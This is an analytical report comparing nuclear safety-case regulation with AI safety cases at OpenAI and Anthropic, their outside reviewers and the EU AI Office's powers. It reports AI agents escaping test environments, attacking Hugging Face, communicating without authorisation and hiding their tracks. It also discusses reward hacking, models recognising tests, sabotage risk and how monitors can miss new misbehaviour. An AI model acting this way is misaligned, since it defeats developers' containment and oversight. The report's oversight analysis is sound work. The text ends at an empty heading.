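The published observations give some idea of how many questions the regulators ask. By September 2019, with more than two years of the UK HPR1000 assessment left, ONR had sent a query numbered 404. The spent-fuel observation a year later was number 50. If ONR numbered both series in order, it sent at least eight queries for every observation, which suggests that most questions did not start as findings of a potential shortfall.

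### What the Nimrod Review found

In 2009, before any of these designs had completed its assessment, Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash found serious faults in the aircraft's safety case and in the checks on it. BAE Systems had drawn up the case a few years before the accident but missed the danger that fuel could reach a hot-air duct and catch fire, the most likely cause of the crash. BAE also left many hazards unresolved without making this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

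The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors gives advice that addresses much of Haddon-Cave's list of common faults:

| Fault in safety cases | What ONR inspectors look for |
|---|---|
| Long, repetitive documents, sometimes padded to justify an invoice | A clear main document that leaves the detail to references |
| Outside authors who may never have seen the aircraft | Ownership by the people responsible for safety, and a part for users in writing and reviewing the case |
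| Old design papers that ignore wear and later modifications | An accurate account of the plant as it is now |
| As much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones | Arguments and evidence in proportion to the risk |
| A case written to prove that the system is safe | An open account of weaknesses and uncertainty |

The guide also includes seven "traps" described by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic safety case", in which the author justifies a known defect to avoid a redesign. Kelly also warned that complicated diagrams of claims and evidence can make both their makers and their readers overconfident. Some AI safety cases use such diagrams, and a reviewer should be able to write out the argument in a few plain paragraphs before accepting such a case.

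When the same faults keep appearing, ONR tells inspectors to look at how the company produces its safety cases, as well as getting the documents corrected. This seems right, because a company can quickly fix a missing reference and still have no one whose job is to challenge the argument.

Designers can make bad submissions even when they have good guidance. The UK HPR1000 designer submitted an ALARP demonstration with no overall conclusion, even though the Nimrod Review had been published 11 years earlier and the regulators had written almost two years earlier to explain what they wanted. ONR caught the problem because its staff read the documents for substance, as QinetiQ could have done for Nimrod.

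### Is the process out of proportion?

In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton published the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. The review described a fragmented and risk-averse system that added cost and delay out of proportion to the benefits. It criticised planning and environmental rules as well as ONR's work. One of its 47 recommendations was to create a commission that would take the lead when several regulators have to make decisions on the same project.

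The ALARP test helps explain how such costs can arise. Suppose a filter costs £3 million and would prevent harm valued at £2 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the designer might still have to install it, because £3 million may not be *grossly* more than £2 million. A designer that meets ONR's numerical targets for radiation doses and risks must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, so it can be hard to know when to stop.

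An AI regulator would face the same choice. In the misuse example, the developer's safety case succeeds if the added risk stays below T. Under a rule like ALARP, the developer would also have to adopt a cheap safeguard that reduced the risk further. This would weaken the incentive to argue for a high threshold but give reviewers more to dispute.

A goal-based approach lets the designer choose how to make its plant safe, and lets the regulator assess a new technology without first writing detailed rules for it. ONR prescribes few numerical limits and no fixed format for a safety case. In its technical guidance, ONR also warns that blindly following a standard in one area can create problems in another. Detailed rules for AI would probably go out of date sooner than rules for reactors.

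The drawback is that a foreign designer often has to write a good deal of new analysis, even when another regulator has approved its reactor. The spent-fuel observation shows why people can disagree about whether that work is worthwhile. The store was at an early stage of design, so a critic could reasonably ask why ONR wanted an analysis of it. But workers would pack the fuel inside a building whose design was already advanced, and changing its layout would be much cheaper before construction. ONR asked for less detail about the store than about the fuel building, which seems a sensible compromise, though one example cannot show whether the whole process is proportionate.

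In November 2025, the government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle. It promised a detailed plan within three months and aimed to finish the reforms within two years.

The nuclear and environmental regulators (ONR, EA and NRW) also offer advice before an assessment begins. The current version of their guidance, *Early regulatory engagement for new nuclear projects*, dates from December 2025 or later. A designer starts with a one-day meeting and may then have up to ten workshops. It can then submit up to six documents on the subjects that concern it most. The regulators send comments within four weeks, the designer has two weeks to reply, and a workshop follows two weeks later. The regulators charge for their time and expect to turn some applicants away after the first meeting.

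Early advice could have spared the UK HPR1000 designer some work if the designer had acted on the letter of October 2018. But giving such advice risks making the regulator part of a company's design process, which ONR tries to avoid. An inspector who has suggested a solution in a workshop may find it harder to criticise that solution two years later. An AI regulator with enough staff could assign different people to the formal review. Whether or not it does, it should publish a record of its advice.

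## Safety cases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and who has reviewed them

When OpenAI and Anthropic began writing safety arguments for their most capable models, no regulator had to approve those arguments. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, can refuse a licence when a company fails to answer their questions. The two companies chose their own outside reviewers and agreed with them on what the reviewers could see and publish. Regulators can still learn from the results which claims developers are prepared to make and which evidence they prefer to withhold.

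### The 2024 proposal

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues proposed that someone inside or outside the company should review a developer's safety case before it goes to the decision-maker. A regulator may be both reviewer and decision-maker.

They also named three problems to solve before anyone could base a decision on such a document. The methods were at an early stage, and nobody knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Developers and regulators also needed review procedures and enough capable staff to carry them out, because a regulator without those staff could add little to a safety case beyond formal approval.

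Buhl and colleagues illustrated the idea with an "inability argument", which claims that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer asks experts which capabilities would be dangerous enough to count as red lines, then tests whether the model crosses any of them. A regulator can check much of this by running the same tests. Once a model crosses a red line, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause harm. These claims are harder to test, especially the second, because it depends on what the model would do in situations no tester has created.

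Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, another company-wide safety framework, describes how OpenAI assesses the models covered by Californian and European law. A developer could follow its own framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the framework's thresholds were wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the safety case to explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable. A regulator should not accept a safety case whose top claim is only that the developer followed its policy.

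### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the work that supports one. In established practice, engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risk from each one, decide how much risk is acceptable and record all of this. They do this from the start of development until the system goes out of service. The safety case draws on those records.

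For an AI developer, this would mean explaining decisions that it made long before the final tests. A company worried about chemical or biological weapons might change its training data or methods to limit what the model learns. Before building a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether better performance would justify losing the ability to read the model's reasoning.

Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in a published template for cyber risks. The template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument explaining why that evidence is enough. Reviewers can easily check for this fault by asking the developer for the sentence that connects each test result to the claim.

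Another disagreement is about company culture. Feakins and colleagues criticise a paper by Hilton and others for implying that arguments about a developer's organisation matter only for less capable systems. They suggest the opposite may be true, because an opaque and powerful system leaves more to the judgement of the people running it.

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are useful. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. Like him, they dislike "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made. Their reply answers the objection for well-made safety cases, but Greenblatt's worry also applies to what a company will write when it has a release date to meet.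 The Nimrod Review found a lot of paper safety in an industry that already knew the proper method.

Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system. A generic approval comes close to a fixed standard if the regulator publishes only a list of conditions. Publishing the reason for each condition as well keeps more of the flexibility they want, because a later reviewer can tell when the reason no longer holds.

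### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of their testing environments and attacked the company Hugging Face, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that over the summer OpenAI's agents had also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide their activity.

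OpenAI paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and alignment means the model reliably acts as its developers intend. On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines under which developers should write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

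The guidelines divide the argument into three parts:

| Part | What the developer has to argue | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The run does not teach the model to misbehave | Checks of the training data and of the graders that score the model's work; records of whether it recognises tests |
| Containment | The model cannot act outside its test environment | Repeated attempts by a red team to find gaps |
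| Monitoring | Staff will notice misbehaviour and stop the run in time | Detection of known kinds of misbehaviour; prompt responses to alerts |

In the first part, the developer looks for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. If the grader rewards this often enough, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models know they are being tested and to set levels at which work must stop. Good behaviour in a test proves much less if the model can tell it is being tested. Setting the stopping level in advance makes it harder for the developer to explain a problem away after seeing the results.

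When reviewing the third part, regulators should note that monitors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour may still miss a new kind, and that adding more examples of the known kinds will not reveal this gap.

### Who signs off

The journalist 卜 describes an approval process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team finishes its safety case, another person looks for weaknesses and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report", to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews.

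Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors are supposed to have enough access to verify it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan to pause every affected run. The company said it was still putting these recommendations into practice.

The dissent report is a good idea, and something like it would fill a gap in the NRC's procedure for topical reports. But the dissenter at OpenAI still works for the company that wants to train the model. A regulator should ask for the dissent report and the training team's reply along with the safety case, because any unresolved disagreements would give the regulator a list of questions to start from.

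The individual vetoes also go further than the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. With an individual veto, one leader can stop a training run even if the others disagree. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, though, so they do not give anyone a veto over deployment.

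A veto also helps only if its holder is willing to use it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took safety concerns seriously. Under the new guidelines, those employees could have filed a dissent report, but they would still have needed a senior leader to act on it. This episode supports Feakins and colleagues' view that a safety case has to cover the organisation as well as the model.

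### What OpenAI cannot yet show

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the account beyond training. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, then to external deployment. It needs a safety review before each move, and OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from the board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must go to the group.

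OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends more on containment and monitoring. When employees and customers start using the model, it has access to more systems and OpenAI relies more on alignment. The company therefore needs its best evidence of alignment when mistakes would do the most damage. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had added a compulsory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use. A regulator would need to know the pass mark and whether anyone changed it after seeing the results.

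OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can limit the harm. As an invented example, suppose containment fails in one run out of 100 and monitoring misses one escape out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, an unnoticed escape will happen in one run out of 10,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding its escape. If monitoring misses half of the escapes, the figure rises to one run in 200. OpenAI's agents did try to cover their tracks, so a reviewer should ask for tests in which a model tries to defeat both layers at once.

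Containment failed again on 20 September, despite the changes OpenAI had made since July. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that a research model in training had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards. These pauses are better evidence than a policy promise that the company will act on bad news, but outsiders still can't see the standard a model must meet before work resumes.

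A regulator would also need a complete list of incidents before accepting any claim that they are rare. DT Next referred to about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked organisations, tried to breach them, or misbehaved in other ways. California's attorney general has sued the company and alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two counts may use different definitions, so the regulator should also have the rule OpenAI used to decide which incidents to list.

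### Outside reviewers at OpenAI

OpenAI allowed two research organisations, Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), to examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack. METR is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

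In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
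| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's proposal; a second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment evaluations, with access to safety case documents | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

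Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims would make a good outline for part of a safety case. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected an attempt. The same problem arose with the short-lived fission products missing from the TRISO data.

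Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion. It may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Readers will then know that something is missing, but they may not know how important it is.

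Critics think the access is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees. None could read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that no standards for this work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

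thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This seems the most important omission for a regulator. Apollo might find that a monitor works well in tests, for example, while nobody checks whether staff left it running during a busy week. The licensed private reviewers proposed in the United States could be given that job, but a regulator could also send its own inspectors.

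Employees may be wary of talking to any of these people. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The public accounts do not settle who is right. Either way, an AI regulator that plans to interview staff should agree with the developer beforehand on what they may disclose, and give employees that rule in writing.

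### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has had METR review several finished risk reports. The first, from October 2025, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It considered whether a misaligned model might act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which until then had mainly dealt with people misusing its models. Anthropic published METR's review along with an internal review by two named employees.

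Anthropic gave METR (2025) both the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, so METR could see exactly what the public version left out. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk and described its insight into the redactions as a major improvement on earlier reviews. A regulator could adopt this arrangement with little extra work, since the developer has to write both versions anyway.

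Anthropic and METR have since repeated the exercise with later documents:

| Document | Models covered | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's published reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a stated scope | Very low but not negligible sabotage risk | One, October 2025 |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | See the discussion below | Two, of the February and March versions |
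| Automated research section of the February 2026 risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model | Very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development | Two, original and updated |

For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic again shared an unredacted version and other materials with METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) first summarizes Anthropic's case and the redactions planned for the public version, then assesses the information and the reasoning. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, and it identified places where more analysis could improve the report.

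METR first reviewed the 11 February version, and Anthropic sent it a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both on 12 March, with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version in content, though perhaps not in wording. METR would publish another review if the public changes affected its opinion.

The same thing happened in May with the section on automated research. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and recommended the original because it dealt with the report as METR had first received it. Publishing both was helpful because readers of the updated review alone might not have known what the first version of the report lacked.

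The order of publication was less satisfactory, because METR gave its opinion on changes before Anthropic had made them in the public document. Readers had to trust that the final text would match. A regulator reviewing an AI safety case should identify the exact file it has approved and check the public version against it, as the NRC does with topical reports.

METR's agreement is worth more than an endorsement by someone who read only the public report, because its reviewers could compare claims with confidential material and ask for better analysis. But Anthropic could refuse to publish a report or share a particular record, and METR had no legal power to force it to.

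Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff the same kind of access as an employee, including office space and internal tools and systems, according to Mint. Some subjects are off limits, including model architectures (the models' internal designs). Anthropic says this information has a high risk of leaking.

### Generic parts and parts tied to one model

None of these documents is a generic safety case for the whole industry, but some parts could be reused:

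| Part | Could it be generic? | What would limit its reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Approval process, including dissent reports and vetoes | Yes, within one company | A change in the people or rules |
| Containment | Partly | A model more capable than those used to test it |
| Monitoring method | Partly | A model whose reasoning is harder to follow |
| Evidence from alignment training | Mostly no | Any new training run |
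| Record of behaviour in internal use | No | A new model, or new tools and permissions |

Anthropic has tried to make some conclusions apply to more than one model. The pilot report covers future models within a stated scope, and its section on automated research also covers any Anthropic model less capable than Opus 4.6. This extension makes sense because if Opus 4.6 cannot automate enough research to create a catastrophic risk, a weaker model probably can't either. The reasoning requires "less capable" to refer to research ability, not to an average score across many tests.

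The same limit would be much weaker for sabotage, because a less capable model might have fewer ways to cause harm but be more inclined to try. A generic case about sabotage would therefore need limits on how developers train a model as well as on what it can do, and new evidence about each model's behaviour.

A reviewer of a containment case should check who attacked the system during testing. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape the test environment. If they fail, the result supports using the same environment for similar or weaker models. It is much weaker evidence about a stronger successor, so the generic approval should expire when the developer trains one, unless the developer repeats the test.

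Monitoring looks easier to reuse because the same software can watch many models. But the software relies partly on what a model writes as it reasons, so a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. Korbak and colleagues mention that Korbak worked on finding the cause of a drop in this "monitorability" in Astra-class models. A regulator that had approved the monitoring method for an earlier class of model would have needed to check whether the approval still held.

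The dismissed researchers had also raised concerns inside OpenAI about new architectures that could make models harder to understand or control. A regulator might want to limit a generic approval to one kind of architecture, but developers regard these designs as some of their most valuable secrets. The regulator could avoid part of this conflict by making approval conditional on measured monitorability. The reviewer would test whether the monitor still worked, and the developer would keep the design confidential.

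For example, a reviewer could plant 300 examples of hidden misbehaviour in ordinary records. If the monitor caught all of them, the calculation used for TRISO particles would give an upper bound of about 3/300, or 1 per cent, on the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 examples with no misses. The bound would apply only to misbehaviour like the planted examples, so the reviewer should write them without telling the developer what they contain.

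OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring system added 20 per cent to the computing used to run the activity it monitored, Help Net Security reported. That gives a company under cost pressure a reason to monitor less. A generic approval should therefore list the activities the monitor must cover, and an inspector should check that the developer hasn't quietly removed any.

### Could developers write a generic case together?

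Monitoring also seems the most likely subject for a joint safety case. In September Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on other developers to help write industry standards and named monitoring as the most urgent starting point. He said the standards should add to compulsory government rules rather than replace them. Researchers from several organisations had already written a position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, and two of the dismissed OpenAI employees were among its lead authors.

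OpenAI later proposed a series of shared thresholds, according to the AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each threshold. The first check would concern monitorability. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model had reached a threshold. It did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

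With those missing details, the proposal would be something a regulator could review. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that several leading developers set up in 2023, could sponsor it, as EPRI did for the TRISO report. The Forum could collect test results from several companies and submit one method for measuring monitorability. Each company would then show in its own safety case that its model and monitor met the conditions.

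OpenAI argues for shared rules because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. That is a good reason to write a generic case together, but the competitors would also share an interest in choosing a threshold that all their current models could pass. EPRI's members had less freedom to choose a convenient threshold, because the main TRISO data came from a government programme. For AI monitoring, a regulator could limit that freedom in a similar way by commissioning the test examples itself and asking each developer to run them before the industry agreed on a pass mark.

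## The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute: legal powers and technical staff

METR could review only the material that Anthropic agreed to share. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order changes, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has none of these powers, but it has tested frontier models since 2023, and its red team regularly gets past the models' safeguards.

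### What developers send to the AI Office

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and hacking. Publishing a model openly does not exempt its developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

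A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers send the AI Office two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers the whole company, while a Safety and Security Model Report normally covers one model.

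| Document | Main contents | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification under the AI Act | The model has crossed the training threshold, or will | Within two weeks of the developer knowing |
| Framework | How the developer finds risks, decides which are acceptable and assigns responsibility for them | Within five business days of the developer confirming it, which must happen at least two weeks before release |
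| Model Report | Why the risks of this model are acceptable, with test results and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Updated Model Report | New evidence, and whether the original reasoning still holds | Within five business days of completion; at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |

The full Model Report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim version on time, with its reasons for going ahead.

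A Model Report is the closest thing in EU practice to a specific safety case. The developer has to justify its claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, state its safety margin and describe conditions that would invalidate this justification. In the misuse example, one such condition might be a new jailbreak that novices can copy from a website. The developer also includes reports from outside evaluators or explains why it has none.

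But a developer does not need the AI Office's approval of its Model Report before release. It can deliver the report and launch the model on the same day, whereas an American reactor designer waits for the NRC's safety evaluation. If reviewers later find a flaw in the argument, people may already have been using the model for weeks.

The Code also leaves developers a lot of choice about what to explain. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI cautiously assumed that it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success.

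Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70 per cent under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, 40 per cent if refusals count as failures, and 57 per cent if the tester leaves them out. A generic safety case for models scoring below 50 per cent would cover this model only if refusals count as failures, so the reviewer needs to know the scoring rule as well as the score.

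Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and to have each developer record what it decided at each point. This would be inexpensive. Reviewers could use the records to compare companies, but not to determine which choice was right, so the AI Office would still need people who could argue that question.

### Relying on a model already assessed

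The Code comes closest to generic approval in its provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. A developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

The developer first needs a "safe reference model". Either this model has been through the Code's full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report, or it was on the market before the Code came out. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards to make a comparison, and must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

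The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk, and the developer has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

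If the model qualifies, its developer does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. The developer may also be exempt from some six-monthly updates and from publishing a summary of its Model Report, but it must still write the report for the AI Office.

If the developer in the misuse example released a smaller, cheaper version of its assistant, the new version would probably qualify, provided it did worse on biology tests and ran behind the same classifiers and identity checks. If the developer then let it order laboratory supplies online, the third condition would become much harder to meet, even though the benchmark scores had not changed.

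This arrangement is weaker in one important respect than an NRC topical report, whose reasoning the NRC has examined and accepted before a plant owner cites it. An AI developer can cite a model whose report the AI Office has only received. The developer also decides, without needing permission, whether the new model is similar enough to the cited one, though the AI Office can challenge that comparison later.

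A model that went on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the Code's assessment. This spares developers from redoing old work, but it treats a lack of known problems as a finding of safety.

Lower benchmark scores are also weak evidence about sabotage. As with Anthropic's risk reports, a reviewer would need to see how the new model behaves before accepting the comparison.

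A reference model can lose its status, for example after a serious incident. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or do the work it skipped. Six months is far too long for a working jailbreak, though a nuclear regulator might find it reasonable for a paperwork problem. In the case of a jailbreak, the AI Office would have to use its other powers in the meantime.

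### From documents to orders

Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the AI Act give the AI Office most of what it needs to carry out a review.

| Article | Power | When the AI Office can use it | Possible use in the misuse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and further information | When it needs them to assess compliance | Ask for all twelve red-teamers' results |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Have its own red team attack the safeguards |
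| 93 | Require changes | When necessary and appropriate | Make the developer strengthen the classifier or withdraw the assistant |

An Article 91 request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These requirements cover much of what the NRC expects of its own questions, but they do not oblige the reviewer to identify the passage that caused the problem or explain what would resolve it, though a good reviewer would do both.

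Before evaluating a model under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then request access to the model through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel of independent specialists, which had 60 members by October 2026, can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office to a danger.

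Article 93 allows the Commission to require safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict sales of the model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing information or access.

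The developer can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. These commitments could work like NRC conditions. For instance, the AI Office might accept an assistant if its developer commits to patching every reported jailbreak within 48 hours. The Office would then need a way to check the patching times, such as reporting a few jailbreaks itself.

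Recalling a model is of limited use once its weights are on thousands of private computers. The AI Office would therefore have to object to an open release before it happened, and it has little chance to do so if it receives the Model Report on launch day.

### The first information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests were the first use of the new powers.

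Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". That label could matter if a company refuses to answer. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq covers requests to model developers under Article 91 separately, and describes information requests in general as legally binding.

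Accounts also differ on who received what. Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

- The first dealt with safety and security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients.
- The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. It dealt with transparency and copyright.

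Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests for information on the two subjects combined, while Arab48 linked the figure to safety and security measures. If Mondaq is right, the AI Office may have questioned only a few companies about safety.

Little is known about the answers. On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission had not named the companies or found that any had broken the law.

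Three days later, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had first read documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient. It asked about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These questions were probably the August requests rather than a new round.

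Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, partly because its duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, and the incidents happened during testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A regulator that can act only after release would miss the stage at which OpenAI's agents did their damage, so an AI law should state whether it covers training and internal use. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

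The published topics are broad. If the AI Office asks a developer to describe its monitoring, it may receive a well-written description of the monitoring policy. It would learn more by asking for existing records, such as every alert from a week chosen by the reviewer and the time someone responded to each. The developer would find it harder to improve those records for the review.

In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was discussing this with OpenAI and Anthropic. Until these environments are ready, AI Office staff can test models through a developer's own interface or hire outside experts.

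When a reviewer tests a model through the developer's interface, the company may be able to see the questions and adjust its classifiers to block them. The AI Office could reduce this risk by using ordinary customer accounts for some tests and keeping part of the question set for later. A separate environment would hide the questions better, but if it held a copy of the model, the Commission would have to protect that copy from the many governments and criminals that would like to steal it.

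The AI Office has been setting up other sources of information. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. A whistleblower could tell reviewers about a red-team result missing from the Model Report. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

### What AISI tests

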